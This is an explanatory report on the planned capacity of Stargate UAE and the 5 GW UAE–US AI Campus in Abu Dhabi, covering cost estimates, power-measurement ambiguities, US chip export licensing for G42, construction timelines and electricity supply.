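# The planned power capacity of Stargate UAE and the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi

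## What was announced and what the capacity figures measure

The UAE–US AI Campus is a planned group of data centers in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Emirati and US governments announced it in May 2025 with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power for computers that train and run artificial intelligence. Stargate UAE, a cluster of computers for OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, accounts for 1 GW of this. The cluster's first 200 megawatts (MW), a fifth of its capacity, are due in 2026.

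As of early December 2026, the 5 GW campus is an announced plan that Emirati officials are revising. Part of the 1 GW Stargate UAE project is under construction, including the first 200 MW, which is due by the end of the month. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centers, listed none of this capacity as running when it was last updated on 23 November 2026.

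### The announcements of May 2025

President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The fullest official account, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), describes a planned 10-square-mile (26-square-kilometer) site with "5GW of capacity for AI data centers", a mix of nuclear, solar and gas power, and a science park. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would build the campus and operate it with several US companies. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and Sheikh Mohamed's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

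The intended customers are mostly American. The Commerce Department described a regional base from which US hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon) could serve the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 km. Distance matters because it adds delay, and light takes about 16 milliseconds to travel 3,200 km through optical fiber. The two governments reserved the computing for US hyperscalers and "approved cloud service providers", and promised to tighten the checks on who the customers are. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centers.

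The first tenant was announced a week later, on 22 May. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI presented the 1 GW cluster as the first foreign site of Stargate, its program for building AI data centers, and expected 200 MW of the cluster to go live in 2026. The joint announcement on the Emirati president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), describes the division of labor. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the computers, its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, and Cisco provides networking and security. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, is a partner with no stated task.

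The developer is G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers, as G42 (2025) confirmed in an October construction update. G42 is also funding the buildings, according to *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, a summary of press coverage on the blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society. It is less clear who is paying for the chips. Epoch AI lists G42 as their likely owner and OpenAI as their user.

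The May 2025 announcements named no tenant for the remaining 4 GW of the campus. By October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and AMD, among others, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

Officials and journalists use the names loosely, which makes the three figures easy to confuse. The Commerce Department uses "Phase 1" for the 1 GW cluster, while *New update on Stargate UAE*, a Gulf News article by Varghese, uses "first phase" for the 200 MW. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Al Otaiba (2025), described the same pair of investments as OpenAI had, but named the 5 GW campus instead of the 1 GW cluster.

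### What the UAE promised in return

In exchange for the campus, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), a White House fact sheet from the same visit. The UAE also committed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion, meaning the transfer of US technology to people or countries that the US government has not approved.

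The matching promise is loosely worded. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, wrote in a social media post quoted by IEEE ComSoc that the UAE "will fund" the American build-out, but under the White House wording a loan or a minority stake might be enough. The fact sheet gives no sum, megawatt figure or deadline for the data centers. Read literally, "those in the UAE" means the data centers that exist there, so the obligation would grow with construction rather than with the planned 5 GW. OpenAI described a narrower commitment, Emirati investment in Stargate's US sites.

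The published text of the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, which is four short paragraphs long, does not settle the matter either. The United States agrees to facilitate the 1 GW data center within the planned 5 GW campus, subject to US security standards. Both governments agree to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and to set up a working group within 30 days. The text does not include the promise to match capacity or mention China.

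Reuters wrote in September 2026 that the UAE had agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other US technology. This condition is very plausible, but the published documents contain only general language about diversion. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, an issue brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, listed a ban on Chinese technology and personnel among the conditions he expected in US export licenses, along with activity logs and inspection rights for US officials. G42 had begun to separate itself from China before the campus existed. Around the time of a 2024 investment by Microsoft, it removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies.

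That Microsoft deal came with a binding agreement between the two companies, a joint compliance committee and provision for arbitration in London. Chavez found nothing equivalent for Stargate UAE, and as of October 2025 he described the detailed security conditions as unresolved. People familiar with the deal told reporters about an annual quota of up to 500,000 chips, but that term has not been published either.

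According to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026), a statement of 5 June, Lutnick and the Emirati official Khaldoon Al Mubarak reviewed a progress report in which the UAE was "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets". Those targets are part of a wider pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years, which covers energy, manufacturing, aviation and other sectors as well as AI. The embassy published no count of US data center capacity, so the statement can't be used to check whether the UAE is keeping the promise to match its domestic capacity in the US.

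### The $30 billion figure

OpenAI and G42 did not disclose a cost in May 2025. The commonly reported figure comes from Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, who told a conference in January 2026 that the campus would cost "more than $30 billion to build". Cabral (2026) reported the speech in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, under the title *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*. Cabral applied the figure to a 5 GW project on 19.2 square kilometers and noted that an early forecast had been about $20 billion. Reuters later applied $30 billion to the 1 GW cluster alone, which makes the cost per gigawatt five times as high.

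The Reuters reading is much more likely to be right. In *Khazna to add 1 GW data centre capacity across key markets*, Khazna's chief strategy officer, Johan Nilerud, told Dayanand that data center capacity costs about $10 million per megawatt. That figure covers the buildings that house the computers, including their cooling and power equipment. At that rate, the buildings for 5 GW would cost $50 billion, excluding chips. The buildings for 1 GW would cost about $10 billion, leaving some $20 billion for other things, presumably mostly computers and networking.

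The minister's $30 billion is known to include construction, but he gave no breakdown, and it is unclear whether the sum also covers the chips, or any of the power plants and grid connections. Independent estimates are too far apart to settle the question. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the full 1 GW at $37.9 billion, nearly four times Khazna's rate, so its figure almost certainly includes the computers. Chavez had earlier estimated about $14.4 billion for the project.

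### Power, energy and the two meanings of a gigawatt

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and equals 1,000 megawatts (MW). Energy is power multiplied by time, so a data center that draws a constant 1 GW uses 1 gigawatt-hour (GWh) in an hour and 8,760 GWh in a year. The full campus at a constant 5 GW would use 43,800 GWh a year. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, compares the 5 GW load to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, which implies national demand of roughly 20 GW.

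Power is easily confused with energy. The IEEE ComSoc post on Stargate UAE, for example, gives the monthly consumption of large data centers in megawatts, a unit of power, when it should use a unit of energy such as megawatt-hours.

The difference matters because power plants are also rated in gigawatts, and a gigawatt of solar panels will not run a gigawatt of computers. According to The National's *Mega clean energy projects to boost AI and data centre growth* (2025), a solar project in Abu Dhabi combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to deliver 1 GW around the clock. A constant 1 GW takes 24 GWh a day. The panels must produce all of this while the sun is up, and the batteries can carry the load for up to 19 hours.

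There is a second ambiguity, and for this project it is the more important one. IT power is what the computing equipment itself uses: chips, memory, storage, networking. Facility power is everything the site draws, so it adds the cooling and the electricity lost in transformers and backup systems. The ratio between them is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

A PUE of 1 would mean that every watt reached the computers. A site that draws 1 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.3 has about 770 MW (1,000 ÷ 1.3) for computing, and cooling and losses take the other 230 MW. Khazna has designed its data centers for a PUE of 1.4, according to a 2024 article in Intelligent CIO Middle East. At that ratio, the same site would have about 714 MW for computing. The table applies both ratios to the three announced figures.

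| Announced figure | Left for computing, if the figure is facility power | Drawn by the whole site, if the figure is IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 143–154 MW | 260–280 MW |
| 1 GW | 714–769 MW | 1.3–1.4 GW |
| 5 GW | 3.6–3.8 GW | 6.5–7 GW |

The official announcements don't specify whether the capacity figures refer to IT power or facility power. The Commerce Department wrote of "capacity for AI data centers", OpenAI of a "1GW Stargate UAE cluster", and the partners jointly of a "1-gigawatt compute cluster".

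Outside sources disagree about whether the capacity figures measure IT power or total facility power. Epoch AI treats the 200 MW and the 1 GW as IT power, while IEEE ComSoc includes cooling and power conversion in the gigawatt. The phrase "compute cluster" fits Epoch AI's reading a little better, as does the description of an earlier Khazna site in Masdar City as having "31.8 MW of IT power capacity". This evidence is weak, but IT power seems the better guess for Stargate UAE. There is hardly any evidence for either reading of the 5 GW, a round number for a whole site that includes a science park.

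### Why planned capacity is a ceiling

On either reading, the planned capacity is the most power the finished site could use, not a count of its computers. To use all of it, G42 and its partners need finished buildings, a matching power supply, chips that the US government has approved for export, and staff to install them and switch them on. The scarcest of these limits how much power they can use. A finished 100 MW building with half its racks empty still counts as 100 MW of capacity, though its computers use at most half of that.

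Epoch AI's entry lists a projected capacity of 1,000 MW for early 2028 and a current capacity of 0 MW. The current figure may be out of date, because Epoch AI's newest satellite image of the site is from 16 November 2025, when two buildings were partly finished. Its timeline has those two buildings operational at 200 MW on 1 December 2026, but that is a forecast based on the November 2025 image rather than an observation.

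A G42 spokesperson told Varghese that neither the rest of the 1 GW, after the first 200 MW, nor the wider 5 GW had a confirmed completion date. Dayanand reported that Khazna plans to add a little over 1 GW by 2030 across all its markets, with more than 400 MW of it abroad. It is unclear whether that total includes Stargate UAE. If it does, Khazna expected to build only a small part of the 5 GW this decade. Reuters now reports that later parts of the campus will probably go to other locations around the country, so the 5 GW may turn out to be a total for several sites.

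The official figures for 2026 differ. In remarks on the UAE Embassy website from about May 2026, the ambassador promised the first 200 MW "very soon". On 5 June, the embassy said the first 500 MW of the campus would come online by the end of the year, and its *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives the same number. Both figures could be correct if another 300 MW on the campus belongs to someone other than Stargate UAE. But the embassy did not name a building or tenant for the extra 300 MW, and Epoch AI found no clear evidence in the November 2025 image that work had started on a third building.

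## How US approval for the chips was given

G42 can put up buildings and arrange electricity without US government approval, but it needs that approval to buy Nvidia's most advanced chips. Since November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has required a license to send such chips to the UAE. In July 2026 it exempted a short list of organizations, including G42, whose exemption expires on 6 April 2027.

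### Why the UAE needed a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, mainly to keep them out of China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those controls a year later and, as the law firm Willkie explained, extended them to many more countries. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups by the risks it sees in them, and the 2023 rule covered groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE was in D:4, the group for concerns about missile technology. It is also a trading hub, from which chips can be shipped on to China.

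In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The UAE fell into the middle tier, where the rule would have capped chip imports. On 13 May 2025, two days before the campus was unveiled, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. That removed the planned cap, but the older license requirement stayed in force.

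### From a reported quota to the first delivery

Reuters reported in May 2025 that the two governments had a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get 20%, or 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to US companies with data centers in the country. Even if this unpublished figure was accurate, it was a ceiling on future licenses, which BIS still had to issue.

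In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the deal was on hold because some US officials feared the chips would end up in China. G42's share of the chips was the most contested part. The licenses were also delayed because Lutnick wanted the promised Emirati investment in the United States settled before the chips left.

US companies operating in the UAE received approval first. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for them, and none for G42. Microsoft then disclosed that it had received licenses in September for GB300s equal in computing power to 60,400 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. It had already accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under the Biden administration. Microsoft's chips serve its own operations, so they don't count toward Stargate UAE.

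On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. "Equivalent" presumably means that a buyer can choose other models with the same total performance. If the reported quota counted chips in the same way, G42 had permission to buy about a third of its share for one year.

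The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the approval but did not list them. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests the details were still under discussion when the department announced the approval. Reports of a first delivery followed in May 2026, six months after the approval.

### The rule of July 2026

BIS changed the legal basis for these exports in a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. BIS moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 to group A:5. Countries in A:5 receive the most favorable treatment that US export rules offer, according to *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

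That move alone would have ended the license requirement for chips, because BIS was enforcing it only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5. BIS therefore made an exception for the UAE, announcing that it would "continue enforcing the license requirement" there. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes the result as an entity-specific framework, in which certain organizations have general permission to receive the chips but the UAE as a country does not.

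Under the exemption, a shipment needs no license if both the ultimate consignee (broadly, the main party abroad that receives the goods) and every end user are approved entities. Conventus Law advises exporters to check both conditions for each transaction. If any end user is not on the approved list, the exporter needs a license even if OpenAI is the consignee.

The approved entities fall into groups with different rights. Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is a separate exception for other sensitive goods, such as thermal imaging cameras used to guard a data center.

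| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Other goods under STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Organizations not on the list | No | No | Not applicable |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or contractors. BIS also left out MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI, but wrote that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX.

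Khazna, which is building Stargate UAE, is not on the list either. BIS extended the American companies' approval to all their subsidiaries, but G42's entry includes only G42 and G42 Cloud Technology. Khazna can build and run the halls without being the consignee for the chips, but the exemption might not apply if it took delivery of them in its own name.

Other organizations can ask BIS to add them. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

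The rule does not limit the number of chips. The November 2025 approval capped G42 at 35,000, but until April 2027 it can receive more than that without a license. BIS also left that approval's security and reporting conditions out of the July exemption. Approved entities must still obey part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts certain uses and users everywhere. Any stricter conditions on license-free chips would have to come from agreements that the two governments have not published.

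### If G42's listing lapses

In the rule's introduction, BIS said that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. It did not define a US company, so it is unclear whether incorporating in the United States would be enough or whether G42 would also need American owners or an American headquarters. This condition does not appear in the rule's binding text, which ends the authorization automatically on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS". G42 would therefore be wise to get that notice even if it became an American company.

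The deadline is about four months away, 270 days after the rule took effect. If G42 reapplied by early March, it would receive a decision within the 30-day limit, before the listing expired.

OpenAI and Oracle, which operate Stargate UAE, keep their own approvals whatever happens to G42's. If one of them took delivery of new chips and they were the only users, the shipments could continue without a license after 6 April. G42 could still own the building. It could probably also pay for the chips, because the test covers the consignee and the end users but not the purchaser.

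If G42 instead received the chips itself and rented them to OpenAI, G42 would probably be the ultimate consignee, and each new shipment would then need a license. Epoch AI lists G42 as the chips' likely owner, but an owner isn't always the consignee, and the contracts that would identify the consignee are not public.

Chips already in the UAE could stay in use after a lapse. The license requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within the country, so a computer that stays in place with the same user needs no new permission. Further exports would need licenses again but would not be banned. G42 could apply for licenses as it did in 2025, and might still have some of its allowance of 35,000 left.

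The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is therefore less exposed than the other 800 MW, most of whose chips have probably not shipped yet. G42's own cloud business would be affected most, because it has no American operator to receive the chips in its place.

### The market argument and the fear of smuggling

The Trump administration's main argument for approval is commercial. It reasons that if American companies don't sell chips to the Gulf, Chinese companies will, and the region's AI will then run on Chinese hardware. The Commerce Department wrote in its November 2025 statement that the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance". Selling the chips also gives the United States leverage, because a customer that depends on American hardware has a reason to follow American rules.

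Critics doubt that China could have supplied the UAE instead. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That is less than half the UAE's reported annual quota, and Chinese buyers wanted those chips too. Kessler also warned that China was catching up quickly. His figure weakens the claim that the UAE had a ready alternative in 2025, but it doesn't show that the UAE will lack one in 2028.

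The diplomatic argument rests on what the UAE has done in return. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) cites the country's commitment to prevent diversion and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. According to the bureau, the UAE also reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in US data centers. G42's earlier removal of Huawei equipment is firmer evidence of alignment than any of these promises, because the company gave something up before the chips arrived.

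Opponents of the deal worry most about smuggling. BIS acknowledged in the July rule that "illicit procurement networks" might try to exploit the UAE's favorable status and its logistics network. In 2025, Sacks, the AI czar, responded to general concerns about smuggling by saying that the equipment is too big to disappear. A rack of Nvidia's current computers weighs about two tons, and an inspector can walk into a data center and count the racks.

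This is a good answer for a cluster like Stargate UAE, which has one site, a known tenant and American operators. It is weaker for chips scattered among smaller buyers, which is one reason to approve recipients one by one. It also depends on someone counting the chips. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but neither the US nor the UAE has published an inspection schedule.

G42 has its own compliance system for American chips, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it says meets US standards for export control and cybersecurity. Such a system can control who enters a building and who gets an account, and can keep records for inspectors. But G42 designed the controls for itself and depends on its customers for revenue, so outside checks matter more than the company's description. The 2024 Microsoft agreement at least gave an American company a formal role in G42's compliance.

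### Remote access and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can rent time on a computer in Abu Dhabi and send its work over the internet, which lets it use the chips without smuggling them. Counting racks would not detect this.

BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, says that US export controls therefore did not bar data centers from selling remote access to customers in restricted countries. This remained the case for most of the project's life. The May 2025 promise to check the campus's customers was a response to this gap in the rules, and the unpublished license conditions presumably were too, but neither was a general legal ban.

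*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, narrowed the gap when it took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data center can't import chips for an American tenant and then rent them to a Chinese one without a license.

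Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, an older chip than the GB300, scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s:

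12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The 35,000 chips in G42's first approval would exceed this limit more than 45 times over, even if each were only as fast as an H100. A Chinese customer could therefore rent only a small part of such a cluster without triggering the control. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that are linked to work as one.

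Chinese customers can still rent computing power below the threshold, and BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. The test depends on what the exporter or operator knows, so a front company with hidden Chinese owners could pass a careless check. However, BIS now requires "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license.

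The main change for Stargate UAE is the remote-access control. Approved status doesn't exempt OpenAI, Oracle and G42 from it, because BIS placed it in part 744, which the July rule had expressly left in force for approved entities. The November rule also imposes new license requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but not on the UAE. BIS announced no change to the list of approved entities or to G42's April deadline.

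The UAE's license requirement for the most powerful chips may have a legal gap. In July, BIS based that requirement on a worldwide one left over from the AI Diffusion Rule, and in November it abolished the worldwide requirement. For somewhat less powerful chips, BIS had named the UAE directly in the regulation. If it did not also name the UAE in the new provision for the most powerful chips, organizations outside the approved list could argue that they no longer need a license for them. BIS very probably did not intend this, since it had taken care to keep the requirement only four months earlier. The November rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS has an early chance to correct any mistake.

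### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Another objection concerns the motives of the people who approved the exports. The Wall Street Journal reported in late January 2026 that an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, had agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump and Witkoff families. The parties signed the deal in January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration. Part of the money went to Trump family companies.

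Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, called the arrangement corruption and urged the administration to reverse its decision to sell the chips. The White House replied that the president takes no part in business deals that would affect his official duties, and World Liberty denied any connection between the investment and the chips. Trump said his sons were handling the business.

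The order of events fits Warren's suspicion but doesn't prove an exchange. The approvals have other plausible explanations, including the commercial and military reasons BIS gave, and the Biden administration had also let Microsoft send advanced chips to the UAE. G42 had to wait for approval until November 2025, after American companies had received their licenses, which would be unexpected if the approvals had simply been bought.

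A conflict of interest is easier to establish than a bribe. When the administration was deciding whether G42 could have the chips, the president's family had already received money from an investor who controlled G42. That gave the president a private reason to favor the company, whether or not he acted on it. The sale was not public when the Commerce Department approved the exports. Five months after Warren called for a reversal, BIS removed the license requirement for G42 until April 2027.

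## Construction, electricity supply and the effect of the Iran war

As of 5 December 2026, neither G42 nor OpenAI has announced that any part of Stargate UAE is running. The first 200 MW missed one senior official's third-quarter target, but the original target was 2026, which leaves until the end of this month. Abu Dhabi can probably supply the first 200 MW without new power plants. The full 5 GW campus would use about a quarter as much electricity as the UAE does now. Since the Iran war began in February 2026, Emirati officials have been reconsidering whether to build the whole campus in one place.

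### The first 200 MW

Land clearing for the first two buildings began around 9 June 2025, according to Epoch AI. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reports that by October, G42 had ordered all the equipment with long delivery times and had received the first mechanical systems. Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, said the company would build "the first operational campus" over the next 18 to 24 months, which would put completion between April and October 2027. G42 said on the same day that delivery was on course for 2026. Al Naqbi may have been referring to a larger part of the site.

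Officials have given several dates in 2026 for the first 200 MW. G42's acting global affairs chief, Talal Al Kaissi, expected it by the end of 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* (2025). In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, which backs G42, promised it for the third quarter. By the time he spoke, more than 5,000 workers were on site and had poured over 100,000 cubic meters of concrete, according to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

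By June 2026 the expected date was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Khazna said in early September that it still planned to start the first 200 MW in the fourth quarter, according to a Bloomberg report that the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah published in Arabic as *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In late October G42 had still not named a day or month, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

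The war began between the December and June statements and may explain the quarter's delay, though none of the companies has said so. Al Mubarak's date may also have been too optimistic from the start, since it was earlier than G42's.

Epoch AI based its forecast of a 1 December start partly on a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman. The Ajman building is more than a year late and is now due in December 2026. In November 2025 the two Stargate buildings looked three to six months behind it, but work on them was faster, so Epoch AI expected them to catch up. If they stayed three to six months behind, they would be ready between March and June 2027, so a delay of a few months would not be surprising.

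Khazna could also announce a start after opening only one of the two 100 MW buildings.

### The other 800 MW

Khazna is building Stargate UAE in five phases, presumably of 200 MW each. In October 2025 Al Naqbi aimed to finish all of them within three years, by October 2028. Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028.

Epoch AI assumes that a 100 MW building takes about 18 months to build. To finish in January 2028, Khazna would have needed to start the last of the eight remaining buildings by about July 2026. There is no public evidence that it did, so October 2028 is more plausible. Meeting that date would still require all eight buildings to be under construction by about April 2027.

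The 800 MW also depends on OpenAI still wanting the space. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that since announcing Stargate UAE, OpenAI has scaled back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad and dropped the Stargate name from newer projects. The Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly also stopped using the name for its first part. These changes are a reason not to treat the 800 MW as certain, but they are weak evidence of a retreat, because a project can change its name and keep its tenant, and OpenAI said in September that it was making good progress on infrastructure in the UAE.

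### Tenants for the other 4 GW

No company is publicly known to have signed up for any of the other 4 GW. Al Kaissi said in October 2025 that G42 was in "deep discussions" with American hyperscalers about it. Semafor listed Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras Systems and Qualcomm among the companies in advanced talks to join the campus. AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm design chips, so they may be more interested in supplying computers than in renting buildings. All these reports predate the war.

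Microsoft has a firm project with Khazna, a 200 MW data center expansion announced in November 2025. *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, by Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), lawyers at King & Spalding, describes it as a project alongside Stargate UAE. The National's *AI growth to drive 500% surge in data centre power demand* (2026) also mentions it separately from the campus. It should therefore not count toward the 4 GW unless Microsoft or G42 says it is part of the campus. Even then, it would explain only 200 of the extra 300 MW that the UAE Embassy expects on the campus this year.

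Khazna said in September that the war had not slowed customer demand. Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can pay for buildings and electricity, but that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies the projects might end up as expensive real estate with no servers. This risk applies much more to the campus's other 4 GW than to Stargate UAE, which has a tenant.

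### Where the electricity would come from

In 2025, G42 named nuclear, solar and gas power as sources for the campus, but this did not commit any particular plant to supplying it. Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), Abu Dhabi's state utility, buys electricity from power plants under long-term contracts and supplies it through a shared grid. A plant can therefore be intended for data centers without being reserved for any one of them.

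| Source | Capacity | Status | Known link to the campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah nuclear plant | 5.6 GW | Running | G42 named nuclear power as a source |
| Masdar's solar and battery project | 1 GW, day and night | Under construction, due in 2027 | Intended for AI data centers in general |
| Al Dhafra gas plant | 1 GW | Financed, due in 2027 | Intended for data centers in general |
| Other new gas plants | Up to about 5 GW by 2028 | Planned, partly under contract | None stated |

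The four reactors at Barakah, the UAE's only nuclear plant, produce about 40 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which existing customers already use. If the campus took some of this electricity, other plants would have to replace it for those customers. At a constant 5 GW, the campus would use more than Barakah's entire output.

The solar and battery project will supply a constant 1 GW from 5.2 GW of panels and costs about $6 billion. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, secured the financing in June 2026, and the project is due to start in 2027, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026).

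TAQA, Abu Dhabi's national energy company, is building the Al Dhafra gas plant for about $980 million and will sell its output to EWEC for 24 years. MEES, an energy newsletter, reported in early 2026 that TAQA and EWEC had completed the financing. The plant has open-cycle turbines, which burn more fuel than combined-cycle turbines but start quickly, so it can back up the solar project on dusty days or when the batteries run low. TAQA and EWEC describe the plant as support for the solar project. The two projects together would therefore probably provide less than 2 GW of constant supply for data centers.

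TAQA's transmission company has also agreed to build grid infrastructure linking the new generating capacity to "new sources of energy demand", according to MEED's *Taqa and Ewec sign Dhafra OCGT and grid contracts*. These sources could include the campus, but the wording does not commit the company to connecting it. No power contract or grid connection reserved for the campus is publicly known.

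The first 200 MW doesn't need to wait for either project. It would draw at most about 280 MW including cooling, or roughly 1% of Abu Dhabi's 25 GW of installed capacity. The buildings still need a working local connection, and neither G42 nor EWEC has published the status of that connection.

The full 5 GW would be much harder to supply. At Masdar's ratio of panels to constant output, it would require 26 GW of solar panels and cost about $30 billion. The UAE's energy minister, Suhail Al Mazrouei, expects the whole country to have just over 22 GW of clean capacity by 2031 (Rahman, 2025, *UAE's clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031*). A 5 GW campus built this decade would therefore depend heavily on gas.

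EWEC is already planning more gas plants, with 2.6 GW of open-cycle capacity by 2027, which probably includes Al Dhafra, and 2.5 GW of combined-cycle capacity by 2028, according to Zawya's *EWEC forecasts nearly emissions free water production by 2031*. EWEC estimated that it would need 9.3 GW of additional gas capacity by 2030, but some of that will come from extending the lives of existing plants. The new plants must also serve a growing population and economy, so the campus can't rely on getting all of their output.

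### Comparison with national demand

At a constant 5 GW, the campus would use 43.8 TWh a year. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that the UAE used 173 TWh in 2025, according to Hundt and colleagues.

43.8 ÷ 173 ≈ 25%

Zanon's claim in The National that the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of current demand is therefore correct if 5 GW is the facility power and the site runs at full load all year. If 5 GW is the IT power, the share is higher. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country Forecast* (2026), a vendor's press release, assumes a PUE of 1.18 for modern desert data centers, below the 1.4 that Khazna used in 2024. The table applies both PUE values and shows the effect of running at an average of 70% of full load.

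| What the 5 GW measures | Average load | Annual use | Compared with 2025 demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 100% | 43.8 TWh | 25% |
| Facility power | 70% | 30.7 TWh | 18% |
| IT power, PUE 1.18 | 100% | 51.7 TWh | 30% |
| IT power, PUE 1.4 | 100% | 61.3 TWh | 35% |
| IT power, PUE 1.4 | 70% | 42.9 TWh | 25% |

A quarter of 2025 demand is a reasonable central estimate of the campus's electricity use, though its share of future demand would be smaller, because that total would include the campus itself and other growth. Stargate UAE alone, with 1 GW of IT power and a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.4, would use up to 12.3 TWh a year, or about 7% of 2025 demand.

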